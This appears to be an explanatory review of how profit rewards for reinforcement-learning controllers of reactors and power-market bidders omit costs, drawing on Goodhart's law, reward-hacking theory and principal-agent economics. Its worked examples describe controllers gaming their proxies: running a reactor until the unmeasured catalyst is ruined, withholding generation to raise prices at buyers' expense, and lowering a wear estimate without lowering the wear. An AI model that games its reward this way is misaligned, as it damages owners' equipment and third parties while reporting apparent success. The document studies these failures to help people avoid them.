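# Reward specification and proxy objectives in profit-maximising reinforcement learning controllers for plants and markets

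## Profit-maximising controllers and what their rewards leave out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total of a numerical score. The program can act as a controller that runs a chemical reactor, steers the turbines of a wind farm or bids a power station's output into an electricity market. The obvious score in each case is profit, or something close to it such as output. The people responsible for the plant also want to preserve the equipment, keep their customers and avoid trouble with the regulator. Everything they want, whether or not it is written down, is the *true objective*. The measurable stand-in that the controller maximises, such as hourly margin, is the *proxy objective*.

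If running a heat exchanger hard wears it out, but the margin doesn't include the cost of that wear, training a controller to maximise margin favours hard running, and the hourly margin looks better.

### A reactor and a power station

For a reactor whose controller sets the feed rate and temperature, the *state* is the full condition of the plant at one moment, including temperatures, concentrations and the age of the catalyst. An *action* is one choice of feed rate and temperature. The plant then moves to a new state, partly by chance. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a toy process in which strong cooling lowers the temperature by one level nine times out of ten and otherwise changes nothing.

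After each action the controller receives a number from the *reward function*, here the hour's margin: product sold, less feed and energy bought. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to what it does. A rule can respond to a disturbance, which a fixed timetable of valve positions cannot. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *discounted return*,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

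where r₁ is the first reward and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024), in *PC-Gym*, a set of simulated chemical processes for testing such controllers, write the problem in this form. The tutorial has costs to minimise instead, which comes to the same thing with the sign reversed.

The discount factor can lead a trained controller to all but ignore a distant cost, even when the reward function includes that cost at the right price. Suppose the controller acts once an hour and a $50,000 charge for a ruined catalyst falls due in 1,000 hours. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the charge counts for about $2 in the discounted sum of rewards. With γ at 0.999, it counts for about $18,400.

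The state also includes variables that the controller never observes. The catalyst, for example, ages even if no instrument measures its condition, and the policy has to act on the available readings.

For a generator that sells into a power market, the state includes the demand forecast, the fuel price, recent market prices and whether the unit is already running. An action is a set of offers for the coming day, each a quantity with a minimum price. The reward is market revenue less the cost of fuel and start-ups. A 100-megawatt unit with fuel costs of $40 per megawatt-hour earns $1,500 in an hour when the market price is $55. The other bidders are part of the environment, like the chemistry in the reactor, but they can change their behaviour in response to the generator's offers.

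In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) writes that many economists work on estimating what the objective is, while engineers typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute and deploy a good policy for it. The engineers' approach has served control engineering well, but something left out of the reward at the start can go unnoticed throughout the project because nobody is responsible for looking for it.

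### The layers of plant control

A learned controller usually works alongside other controllers in a plant. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual hierarchy. At the top, *real-time optimisation* uses current prices and a steady-state model of the plant to compute the most profitable operating point every few hours or days. Below it, *model predictive control* steers the plant to that point. It predicts the plant's behaviour over a short horizon, picks the inputs that track the target within the constraints, applies the first of them, then measures again and repeats the calculation. At the bottom, the regulatory layer works within seconds, mostly through PID controllers, which are simple feedback loops that respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

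Machine learning can support or replace any of these layers. At the bottom, reinforcement learning mostly helps to tune PID loops, and the reward is usually some measure of how closely a variable follows its setpoint. Profit enters the reward higher up, where the controller chooses the setpoints. Bloor and colleagues note in their tutorial that this layer does not always need reinforcement learning. If the plant settles much faster than prices move, ordinary methods can solve a separate optimisation problem for each new price. The case for learning a policy is stronger when the plant and prices move at similar speeds, as when a plant shifts production towards hours of cheap electricity and each shift affects its later operation.

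The tutorial describes one design in which a learned scheduler finds the profitable setpoints and model predictive control, in a layer below, keeps the plant within its constraints. This division of labour is sensible, but the lower layer enforces only the constraints it is given, so a limit missing from both layers is still unprotected.

### Why profit pushes a plant to its limits

If every extra tonne of feed earns more than it costs, profit rises with the feed rate, and the best rate is the highest that the limits allow. The limit might be the top speed of a compressor or the purity required by a sales contract. Some variables have a best value in the middle of their range (above a certain reactor temperature, for example, by-products reduce the yield), but the most profitable operating point for a plant is usually at several limits at once.

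Control engineers call such a limit an *active constraint*. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines it as one that the plant should hold at its limiting value to reach the economic optimum, and regards tracking these constraints as usually the most important part of economic operation. In one of his examples, a gas well feeds a separator, and the operator asks for a fully open feed valve to maximise production. Opening the valve lowers the pressure in the well, which may damage the reservoir below 170 bar, so a pressure controller takes over the valve and holds the well at 170 bar. If the downstream compressor reaches full speed first, it sets the limit instead.

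A plant running exactly at a limit would cross it at every disturbance, so plants keep a distance from the limit, called the *back-off*. Back-off costs money. Suppose a reactor earns $4,000 an hour, has a temperature limit of 170 °C, and produces half a per cent more for each extra degree. A controller that lets the temperature wander by three degrees must aim at 167 °C. One that holds it within a degree can aim at 169 °C, which brings in an extra $40 an hour, or about $350,000 in a year of continuous running. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* therefore looks for the control structure that loses least to back-off. For a simulated ethyl benzene plant facing a worst-case change in its feed, *Plantwide Control for Economically Optimal Operation of An Ethyl Benzene Process* reports an advantage of about 5% for a better structure over a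 conventional one.

An economic controller that runs close to its limits is therefore working as intended. But the old back-off from those limits may have done more than absorb disturbances. A three-degree margin can also protect the reactor tubes, even though nobody chose it for that purpose, and that protection is lost when a better controller removes the margin.

### Three kinds of constraint

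What happens at a limit depends on whether anyone measures the quantity, and on whether anything in the control system responds to the measurement.

Some constraints are measured and enforced. *PC-Gym* lists safety limits, equipment capabilities and product quality among the constraints a process controller may face. The strictest form of enforcement is an interlock, separate logic that stops the plant. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) uses a version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, that shuts down when reactor pressure exceeds 3,000 kilopascals gauge or reactor temperature exceeds 175 °C. Softer forms include a *quality bound*, which is a limit on a measured property such as purity, and a penalty in the reward for crossing it. A constrained Markov decision process keeps such penalties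 separate from the reward and caps their expected totals. In a power market, software similarly enforces the price cap by rejecting any offer above it.

Other constraints are measured but not enforced. The plant's database may hold years of readings on compressor vibration or nitrogen oxides in the flue gas, which an engineer checks once a month but the controller never receives. Similarly, the market operator keeps records of a generator's offers, which an investigator can compare with fuel costs long after the generator has been paid.

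The other quantities that the reward leaves out are not measured. Corrosion under insulation and the slow stretching of hot metal may be found only at the next shutdown. Even in the Tennessee Eastman simulation, whose builders know all 50 state variables, the control system uses 41 noisy measurements.

It makes no difference to the controller whether a reading is unconnected or does not exist. The term *unmeasured constraint* is therefore useful in a broad sense, for any limit or cost that matters to someone but appears in neither the reward nor the enforced bounds. The people in charge still have good reason to distinguish the two cases. If the vibration data exist, someone can plot them right away and see whether the new controller has made the vibration worse, whereas finding hidden corrosion requires an inspection and perhaps a shutdown.

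A constraint can also go from enforced to unmeasured while the reward function stays the same. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* points out that composition analysers are frequently out of service in routine operation. A purity limit that the plant enforces in the morning can therefore go unmeasured by the afternoon.

### Whose interest the reward omits

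When a reward leaves out a harm, it matters who bears it. Leaving out catalyst life affects the owner, leaving out a property that the purity test does not cover, such as how quickly a plastic turns brittle, affects the customer, and leaving out emissions affects the public.

The main distinction in *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) is between direct and social alignment. An AI system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of its effects on other parties. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone affected. A controller can therefore be perfectly aligned with its operator without being aligned with society.

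Suppose the generator from before offers only 80 of its 100 megawatts, and the shortage raises the price from $55 to $70 per megawatt-hour. Its profit for the hour rises from $1,500 to $2,400. If buyers in that market take 1,000 megawatt-hours, they pay $15,000 more in total. The reward function measures the owner's earnings correctly but leaves out the buyers' costs, so a learning algorithm that finds this strategy is rewarded for it.

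The remedy depends on who bears the loss. An owner who learns that the controller is using up catalyst too quickly will want to correct the reward, because the loss is the owner's. The same owner can't be relied on to add a term for other people's electricity bills. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment generally needs outside intervention through laws, norms and markets, both to enforce existing norms on those who develop and operate AI systems and to design new ones. Customers are an intermediate case, because they can write a missing property into the next contract once they notice it.

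Some omissions from the reward hurt several parties at once. When a gas reservoir is damaged, the company loses future production, and the public loses too if the state owns the gas. The parties may then easily agree that something is missing from the reward but still dispute what price to put on it.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The general observation behind these cases, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy, and each tended to choose the monetary measure with the most stable past relation to national income and inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone relies on it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person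 account on an unsigned blog that appears to reproduce Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line". It adds that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target.

Goodhart's law applies even without a learning algorithm. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) repeats an older account of Soviet factories that met their production targets at the expense of important things the targets didn't cover. Machine learning adds *optimisation pressure*, because longer training, a larger model or a wider search over actions optimises the proxy more strongly than a factory director could.

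Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart arises from noise, because selecting for a high measurement also selects for errors that inflate it. Suppose a plant tries 100 combinations of feed and temperature for a day each. True daily margins vary between combinations with a standard deviation of $500, as does the measurement noise, and both are normally distributed. The winner will look about $1,770 better than average, but its true advantage will be about half that. The effect is fairly mild here, since the winner is still a good choice, but Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. When the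 gap between measure and goal has a long tail, over-optimising the measure can become useless for the goal or harmful to it.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation drives the system into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance. A wind-farm controller that used these readings to limit the load on its blades would underestimate the load in a storm, when the estimate matters most. Similarly, in the reactor, a purity formula that engineers fitted between 160 and 170 °C may be badly wrong at 178 °C.

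*Causal* Goodhart arises when the intervention changes the relation. If a developer plans a wind farm from past wind speeds and then builds enough turbines, the turbines slow the wind that the plan relied on. Past power prices similarly mislead a large generator that changes how it bids, because they come from a market without its new bids. These mistakes can happen even when the data are accurate.

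The *adversarial* variant involves another party with its own goals. If a refinery accepts crude oil based on a single test, a supplier can blend poor oil to pass it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, instead applies the term to a trained policy that actively manipulates its own proxy. This distinction partly disappears in markets, because the market operator sees a bidding algorithm that exploits a payment rule as the other party, however its owner sees it.

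### What counts as reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy objective in a way that lowers the true objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward overoptimisation among the terms for the same or closely related problems. People also use "reward hacking" loosely for any controller that disappoints them, which makes it harder to decide how to fix it.

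In this example, a reactor controller's reward is margin, and the only other thing that matters is wear, which the reward omits. The figures are invented and are in dollars per hour. The *baseline controller* is the existing conventional one.

| Controller | Margin (proxy) | Wear (omitted) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| A | 850 | 90 | 760 |
| B | 1,200 | 180 | 1,020 |
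| C | 1,300 | 600 | 700 |

Controller A scores worse than the baseline on the reward it was trained on, probably because it is under-trained or its learning method does not suit the plant. More or better training may fix this. Controller B makes an ordinary trade-off: it wears the equipment faster, but the extra margin more than pays for the wear. Only C is reward hacking, and more training on the same reward would probably make it worse. The plant's accounts show only margin, on which C ranks first.

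It helps to write down trade-offs, because they can look alarming from outside. Skogestad's paper gives the example of a cattle barn with one fan, where carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature above 5 °C. On a very cold day the fan cannot achieve both, so the design gives air quality priority and accepts a colder barn. The designer made that choice in advance, but a visitor who saw only the thermometer might suspect a defect.

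*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines reward hacking by comparison with a baseline. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations that some base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy achieved. The first condition excludes simple mistakes. If a programmer enters the power price with the wrong sign, the controller will perform very badly, but this isn't hacking because the reward was never a proxy for profit. Under the second condition, a result that is better than the old controller's but well short of the best possible need not count as hacking.

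This definition suits plants, which nearly always have an existing controller to compare with, but it makes the result depend on how good that controller is. Against a badly tuned baseline worth $650 an hour, controller C would pass while still doing $600 an hour of damage to the reactor tubes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that leaving terms out to keep the reward narrow and simple does not usually produce a proxy that is safe to optimise either.

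## What optimisation does to quantities the reward omits

The damage from leaving a cost out of the reward depends on how strongly the controller optimises what the reward includes. In this invented example, a reactor has one setting, operating severity x, which runs from 0 (idle) to 10 (as hot and fast as the equipment allows). Measured profit per hour is 20x − x². Purity is 99.5 − 0.1x per cent, and the sales contract requires at least 98.5 per cent. Catalyst wear costs 0.1x³ per hour, but no instrument measures it and the reward omits it.

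| Severity x | Measured profit | Purity (%) | Catalyst wear (omitted) | True profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.00 | 99.30 | 0.80 | 35.20 |
| 4 | 64.00 | 99.10 | 6.40 | 57.60 |
| 5.5 | 79.75 | 98.95 | 16.64 | 63.11 |
| 8 | 96.00 | 98.70 | 51.20 | 44.80 |
| 10 | 100.00 | 98.50 | 100.00 | 0.00 |

A controller that maximises measured profit settles at severity 10, where purity is exactly at its bound. This setting satisfies every constraint the controller was given, but the plant's true profit is the same as if it were switched off. True profit peaks at about 63, near severity 5.5.

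Up to that point the omission is hard to notice. Between severities 2 and 4, measured profit rises by 28 and true profit by 22.4, so a trial in that range would make the controller look like a success. Between 8 and 10, measured profit gains only 4 while true profit loses 44.8. The last few per cent of measured profit reduce true profit the most because the measured profit curve flattens as the wear curve steepens.

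### A shared limit and an incomplete proxy

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this pattern. It describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes that a person values. For a reactor, these might be output, purity and the condition of the catalyst. The person's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. The attributes share a limit, C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so once the limit binds, more of one means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

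The designer gives the optimiser a proxy that increases with fewer than L of the attributes and ignores the rest. The optimiser then changes the world step by step, always within the shared limit, until the proxy is as high as possible.

By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. If the catalyst, which the proxy omits, were still above its floor in a final state, it could deteriorate slightly. Because C rises with every attribute, this would free a little room under the shared limit, which the optimiser could use for slightly more output. The proxy counts the output but not the catalyst, so the new state would score higher, and the old one could not have been final.

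The argument applies whenever a controller can increase output by letting the catalyst get worse, regardless of how much anyone cares about the catalyst. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since the lowest level the catalyst can reach might be acceptable.

Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the outcome is bad. For any given level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, complete optimisation ends at or below any chosen level of utility, however low, provided the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, an optimiser can pursue some incomplete proxy to the end without utility staying low.

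Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

the utility gained per unit of the shared limit that the attribute uses up. If sensitivities fall towards zero as attributes grow, then, with some technical conditions, Theorem 2 applies. The invented reactor has a similar shape. Going from severity 2 to 3 adds 15 to measured profit and 1.9 to wear, whereas going from 8 to 9 adds 3 and 21.7.

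How much the person loses depends on how low the omitted attributes can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising a proxy made of only the first two leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. The loss stops at about 30% because pushing the omitted attributes below zero would not raise the proxy any further. In a plant, the loss from a ruined catalyst is similarly limited to the cost of replacing it and the lost production, but a ruptured vessel can cause far greater losses.

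### When an omission does no harm

Theorem 1 assumes that giving up some of one quantity always allows a gain in another, but many quantities in a plant don't compete with profit. If the catalyst aged at a constant cost of 10 an hour however hard the reactor ran, true profit would be measured profit minus 10, and both would peak at severity 10. Leaving the cost out would overstate profit, but the controller would still choose the right severity. Some omitted quantities even improve with the measured ones. Keeping heat exchanger tubes clean saves fuel and can also slow corrosion beneath the deposits, so a controller that saves fuel this way can protect the tubes even if its reward omits corrosion.

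Competition can also end before the omitted quantity reaches its limit. If measured profit in the example were 12x − x², it would peak at severity 6, and the controller would stop there because further wear would not raise measured profit. Wear would reach 21.6 instead of 100, so the catalyst would not be at its floor. Omitting wear from the reward would still reduce true profit to 14.4, from a possible 25.7.

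A limit on another quantity may also protect the one the reward omits. With the original profit curve and a purity bound of 98.9% instead of 98.5%, the controller would have to stop at severity 6, where true profit is 62.4, almost the maximum. The customer who asked for the purer product would have protected the catalyst by accident, as a generous back-off can protect reactor tubes. That protection would end if the customer later accepted 98.5%.

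For each quantity missing from the reward, the designer needs to know whether the controller could raise its score by making that quantity worse, and how bad it could get. Even if the reward omits many quantities, only one or two may matter.

### Updating the proxy over time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to prevent the optimiser from changing the omitted attributes, so that every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. They concede that this is hard to do for a large and unknown set of attributes. It would also be useless in the invented reactor, where severity is the only setting and the controller could hold wear constant only by never changing severity.

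The other remedy is interaction, in which a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the optimiser a new proxy, keeps the old one or switches the optimiser off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an optimiser might sacrifice a great deal of catalyst for a trivial gain in output, and then the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only as far as the gains in the proxy require.

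With an efficient optimiser, the person should include in the proxy the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Any gain in that proxy is then a true gain, provided the world stays close to its present state. As the world moves away from that state, the ranking of sensitivities may change, and the person has to choose again. The guarantee therefore holds only if the optimiser moves the world a short distance between reviews. A combined version, in which each new proxy contains the most and the least sensitive attributes and the optimiser holds all others constant, converges to the best possible state.

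In the reactor, this could mean raising severity by one unit, inspecting the catalyst and continuing only if true profit has risen. The step from 4 to 5 adds 11 to measured profit and 6.1 to wear, so the operators would continue. The step from 5 to 6 adds 9 to measured profit and 9.1 to wear, so true profit would fall by 0.1 an hour and the operators would go back. If the controller could instead go from 5 to 10 between two inspections, true profit would fall from 62.5 to zero before anyone had a reason to intervene.

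The model's weakness when applied to a plant is its assumption that the person sees every attribute at each review, including those the proxy omits. Inspecting a catalyst inside a sealed reactor may require a shutdown, and if wear takes a year to show, monthly reviews of the reward do little to help.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent with very good knowledge of its environment that optimises a fixed objective, one that scores only outcomes and not the actions that led to them. Under the paper's conditions, a safe objective of this kind would need an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results.

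The invented reactor shows the same ordering on a small scale. An operator who picks a severity at random every hour earns a true profit of about 42 on average, while a perfect optimiser of measured profit earns zero and one that stops searching at a severity of 5.5 earns 63. But the theorems of Marklund and colleagues concern agents with a vast range of possible strategies, such as one that writes and maintains the software of an energy grid. A controller that moves six valves within fixed ranges has far fewer ways to do harm, and its designers have far less to specify. The result is therefore more worrying for a company that plans to give such a controller more to control than for one that keeps its role narrow.

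### Paying for output when nobody measures care

Economists studied the same problem in workers long before anyone trained a controller on profit. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In one example, similar to the reactor, workers paid by the piece may abuse shared equipment or take too little care of it, even if the firm can check the quality of the product.

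Suppose that the firm measures output but not care of the machine, and that the worker takes some care even without pay for it. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus per unit of output in their model is

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the firm of a little more output and a little more care. C₂₂ is how fast the burden of extra care grows as the worker takes more care, and C₁₂ is how fast it grows as output rises. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the two tasks compete and the bonus should be 6 instead of 10. If the ratio is −0.5, because handling the machine for production makes it easier to look after, the bonus should be 14. The right reward for a measured task therefore depends on how that task interacts with the unmeasured one.

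Holmstrom and Milgrom then treat the unmeasured task as preserving the value of an asset. If the firm owns the asset and needs both output and care, and the worker can attend to either equally easily, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for output. If the worker owns the asset, strong rewards for output are appropriate, because the worker also bears the loss in value from wearing it out. They find this pattern in American fast-food chains, where franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. This is consistent with the theory, though the chains may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

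Not all of this carries over to a learned controller. A fixed wage works in the model because people will do some work without extra pay and will divide it as the employer asks. A constant reward gives a learning algorithm nothing to improve. A weaker bonus has no equivalent either, because halving every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Reducing the profit term has an effect only if the reward includes another term, such as a penalty for moving the valves.

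Holmstrom and Milgrom also observe that employers use constraints in place of incentives when performance is hard to assess, for example by restricting private business during working hours. This conclusion transfers better to the reactor, where the equivalent is a cap on severity, which doesn't require measuring wear.

The obvious alternative, giving a large weight to an estimate of the wear, however rough, could lead a controller to lower the estimate without lowering the wear. In *misaligned agents* (2026), a successor to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that models managers' pay, stronger incentives on a poorly measured dimension similarly worsen gaming and the misallocation of resources.

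Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems directly. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and its evaluators measure only some of them. The agent's behaviour follows the evaluation to a degree λ and the true objective to a degree 1 − λ. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured dimensions never get more than their ideal share of effort, and normally get less. For each dimension they define a *distortion index*, the weight that effectively guides the agent divided by the true weight:

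- λ × (reward weight / true weight) + (1 − λ) for a measured dimension
- 1 − λ for an unmeasured one.

A controller that learns only from its reward has a λ of practically 1, so its index for wear is practically zero.

Wang and Huang present the index as a way to predict distortions before deployment. Contrary to their claim, a measured dimension with an index below 1 doesn't necessarily get too little effort. Suppose one measured and one unmeasured dimension have equal true weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. If λ is 0.8 and the reward weight is 0.875 of the true weight, the indices are 0.9 and 0.2. The measured dimension then gets about 95% of the effort, when the ideal is half. An index can therefore mislead unless it is compared with the others. The index also can't rank the omitted dimensions, because they all have the same value, and it is no help with a dimension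 that nobody has thought of.

### How well a measure lines up with true value

Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk. The distortion has a simple geometric form, which Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives for two actions, a₁ and a₂. Leaving out noise, the true contribution y and the measured performance p are

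y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂  and  p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂.

The agent receives a bonus b per unit of p, and the actions cost it ½a₁² + ½a₂². It does best to choose a₁ = g₁b and a₂ = g₂b, so its effort goes where the measure responds, whatever the true value of that effort. Substituting these choices into the total surplus, y minus the cost of the actions, and maximising over b gives

b* = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (‖f‖ / ‖g‖) cos θ,

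where θ is the angle between the vectors f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂). The ratio of lengths corrects for the measure's scale. The cosine records alignment: 1 if the measure rewards actions in the same proportions as true value does, and 0 if improving the measure does nothing for true value. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, credit the basic model to the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie.

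*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that the square of the cosine is the share of the best possible surplus that a risk-neutral agent can deliver under the measure. Suppose a unit of effort on better setpoints adds 4 to true value and a unit on catalyst care adds 3. A measure that counts setpoints in full and omits catalyst care has a cosine of 0.8, so the agent can deliver 64% of the best surplus. If the measure also includes catalyst care at 1.5, half its true value, the share rises to 92%. In this model, including even a badly underweighted term is much better than omitting it, provided the agent can't game it.

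The plain cosine is correct only when the actions are independent and equally costly. In one of Budde's examples, the squared cosine between measure and value is 1/2, but the agent delivers 3/4 of the best surplus because the two actions make each other easier. The relevant alignment is that of the resulting actions. This matters in a plant, where changing the feed rate also changes the temperature.

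A measure can correlate highly with true value and still be a poor objective to reward. Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying this point, and gives the example of a division's earnings and its company's share price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may correlate strongly even if paying managers for earnings leads them to neglect the long term. Similarly, a plant's measured margin and true profit move together whenever the product price changes, but the controller can't influence that price.

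A correlation between measured and true profit may hold only locally, even when it comes from the controller's own choices. In the invented reactor, the correlation is 0.99 across severities 2, 3, 4 and 5. With a single setting, the cosine can only be 1 or −1. It is 1 below the true optimum and −1 above it, so a year of data from mild operation would not reveal the reversal.

### Proxies that no policy can exploit

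Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if, among the policies under consideration, one policy has a higher expected proxy return than another but a lower expected true return. Otherwise they are *unhackable*, and moving to a policy with a higher expected proxy return cannot lower the expected true return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, all worth the same to the owner. A proxy that omits one room and rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Omitting a second room looks like the same kind of simplification, but a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

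The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues is that if the set of policies includes every small variation around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies in the set exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This is because expected return is linear in how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. In the space of these frequencies, the policies with equal return under one reward lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward are parallel, some small change of policy will raise one return and lower the other.

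The invented reactor shows how this can happen even where the proxy seems safe. Among fixed severities between 0 and 5, a higher measured profit always means a higher true profit. This no longer holds if the controller can vary severity from hour to hour. Running steadily at 3 gives a measured profit of 51 and a true profit of 48.3. Running at 5 for 70% of the hours and idling for the rest raises average measured profit to 52.5 but lowers average true profit to 43.75, because wear rises faster than in proportion to severity.

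The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, such as the set of all policies within some small distance of the best proxy return. It also applies to the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. It doesn't apply to finite sets. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. This result covers a plant whose controller can choose only among a dozen approved operating schedules. But it guarantees only that such a proxy exists, and hourly margin might not be one.

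The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict and describes hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition treats a loss of 0.1 like a loss of 44.8. It also counts pairs of policies in which the one with the lower proxy return is so obscure that training would never find it. The paper cites experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues in which optimising a constructed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is therefore a good reason to reject any claim that a profit reward is safe by design, but an operator can't use it to predict whether a particular controller will cause damage. Its proofs also cover only problems with finitely many states and actions, whereas temperatures and flows are continuous.

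### When large errors are common

The results so far concern costs that the reward systematically omits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead treat the gap between measure and goal as random and study what happens as selection on the measure becomes stricter. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of G. They keep only the candidates with the highest values of M, say the top 1%, and examine the correlation between M and G among them. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to zero and *strong* if it becomes negative.

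Which form appears depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions. If both are normal, the correlation fades extremely slowly. If the goal is bounded and the error is exponential, the expected goal rises with the measure and then levels off. An exponential error that passes a threshold exceeds it by the same average amount, however high the threshold is, so beyond a certain point a higher measure gives no more information about the goal.

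When errors follow a power law, very large errors are much more common, and the expected excess over a threshold grows in proportion to the threshold. A candidate with a poor true value needs a larger error to reach the top group, and once there it tends to exceed the cutoff by more. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse candidates. For a bounded goal, the expected true value first rises as selection strengthens, then falls back to its value without selection.

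As a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation between measure and goal. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, the limit at 0.99 is roughly one candidate in 50 billion. Heavy tails in the goal itself make the measure more reliable at the top if very good candidates are more common than very large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same progression from weak to strong to the objectives of AI systems in general.

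*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the strong assumption of independence and redefines the terms by what happens to the goal. In the benign form, the correlation vanishes but the goal still rises towards its maximum. In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of the maximum. In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. The table uses these newer definitions.

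| True goal | Error | Relation | What happens to the goal | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, with smaller variance | Independent or correlated | Keeps rising | Benign |
| Bounded | Exponential | Independent | Rises, then levels off | Weak |
| Bounded | Power law | Independent | Rises, then falls back to its average | Weak (strong in the older sense) |
| Exponential | Power law | Large errors go with low goals | Falls to its minimum | Strong |

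In the last case, a lighter tail makes the outcome worse, the opposite of what the independent model suggests. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal shrinks roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where m is the threshold on the measure, η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η at 1 and m at 10, the expected goal is about 0.01 when b is 3 and about 0.001 when b is 4. This is one constructed example, not a general law, but it shows that we can't predict the outcome from the shape of the error's tail unless we also know how errors relate to the goal.

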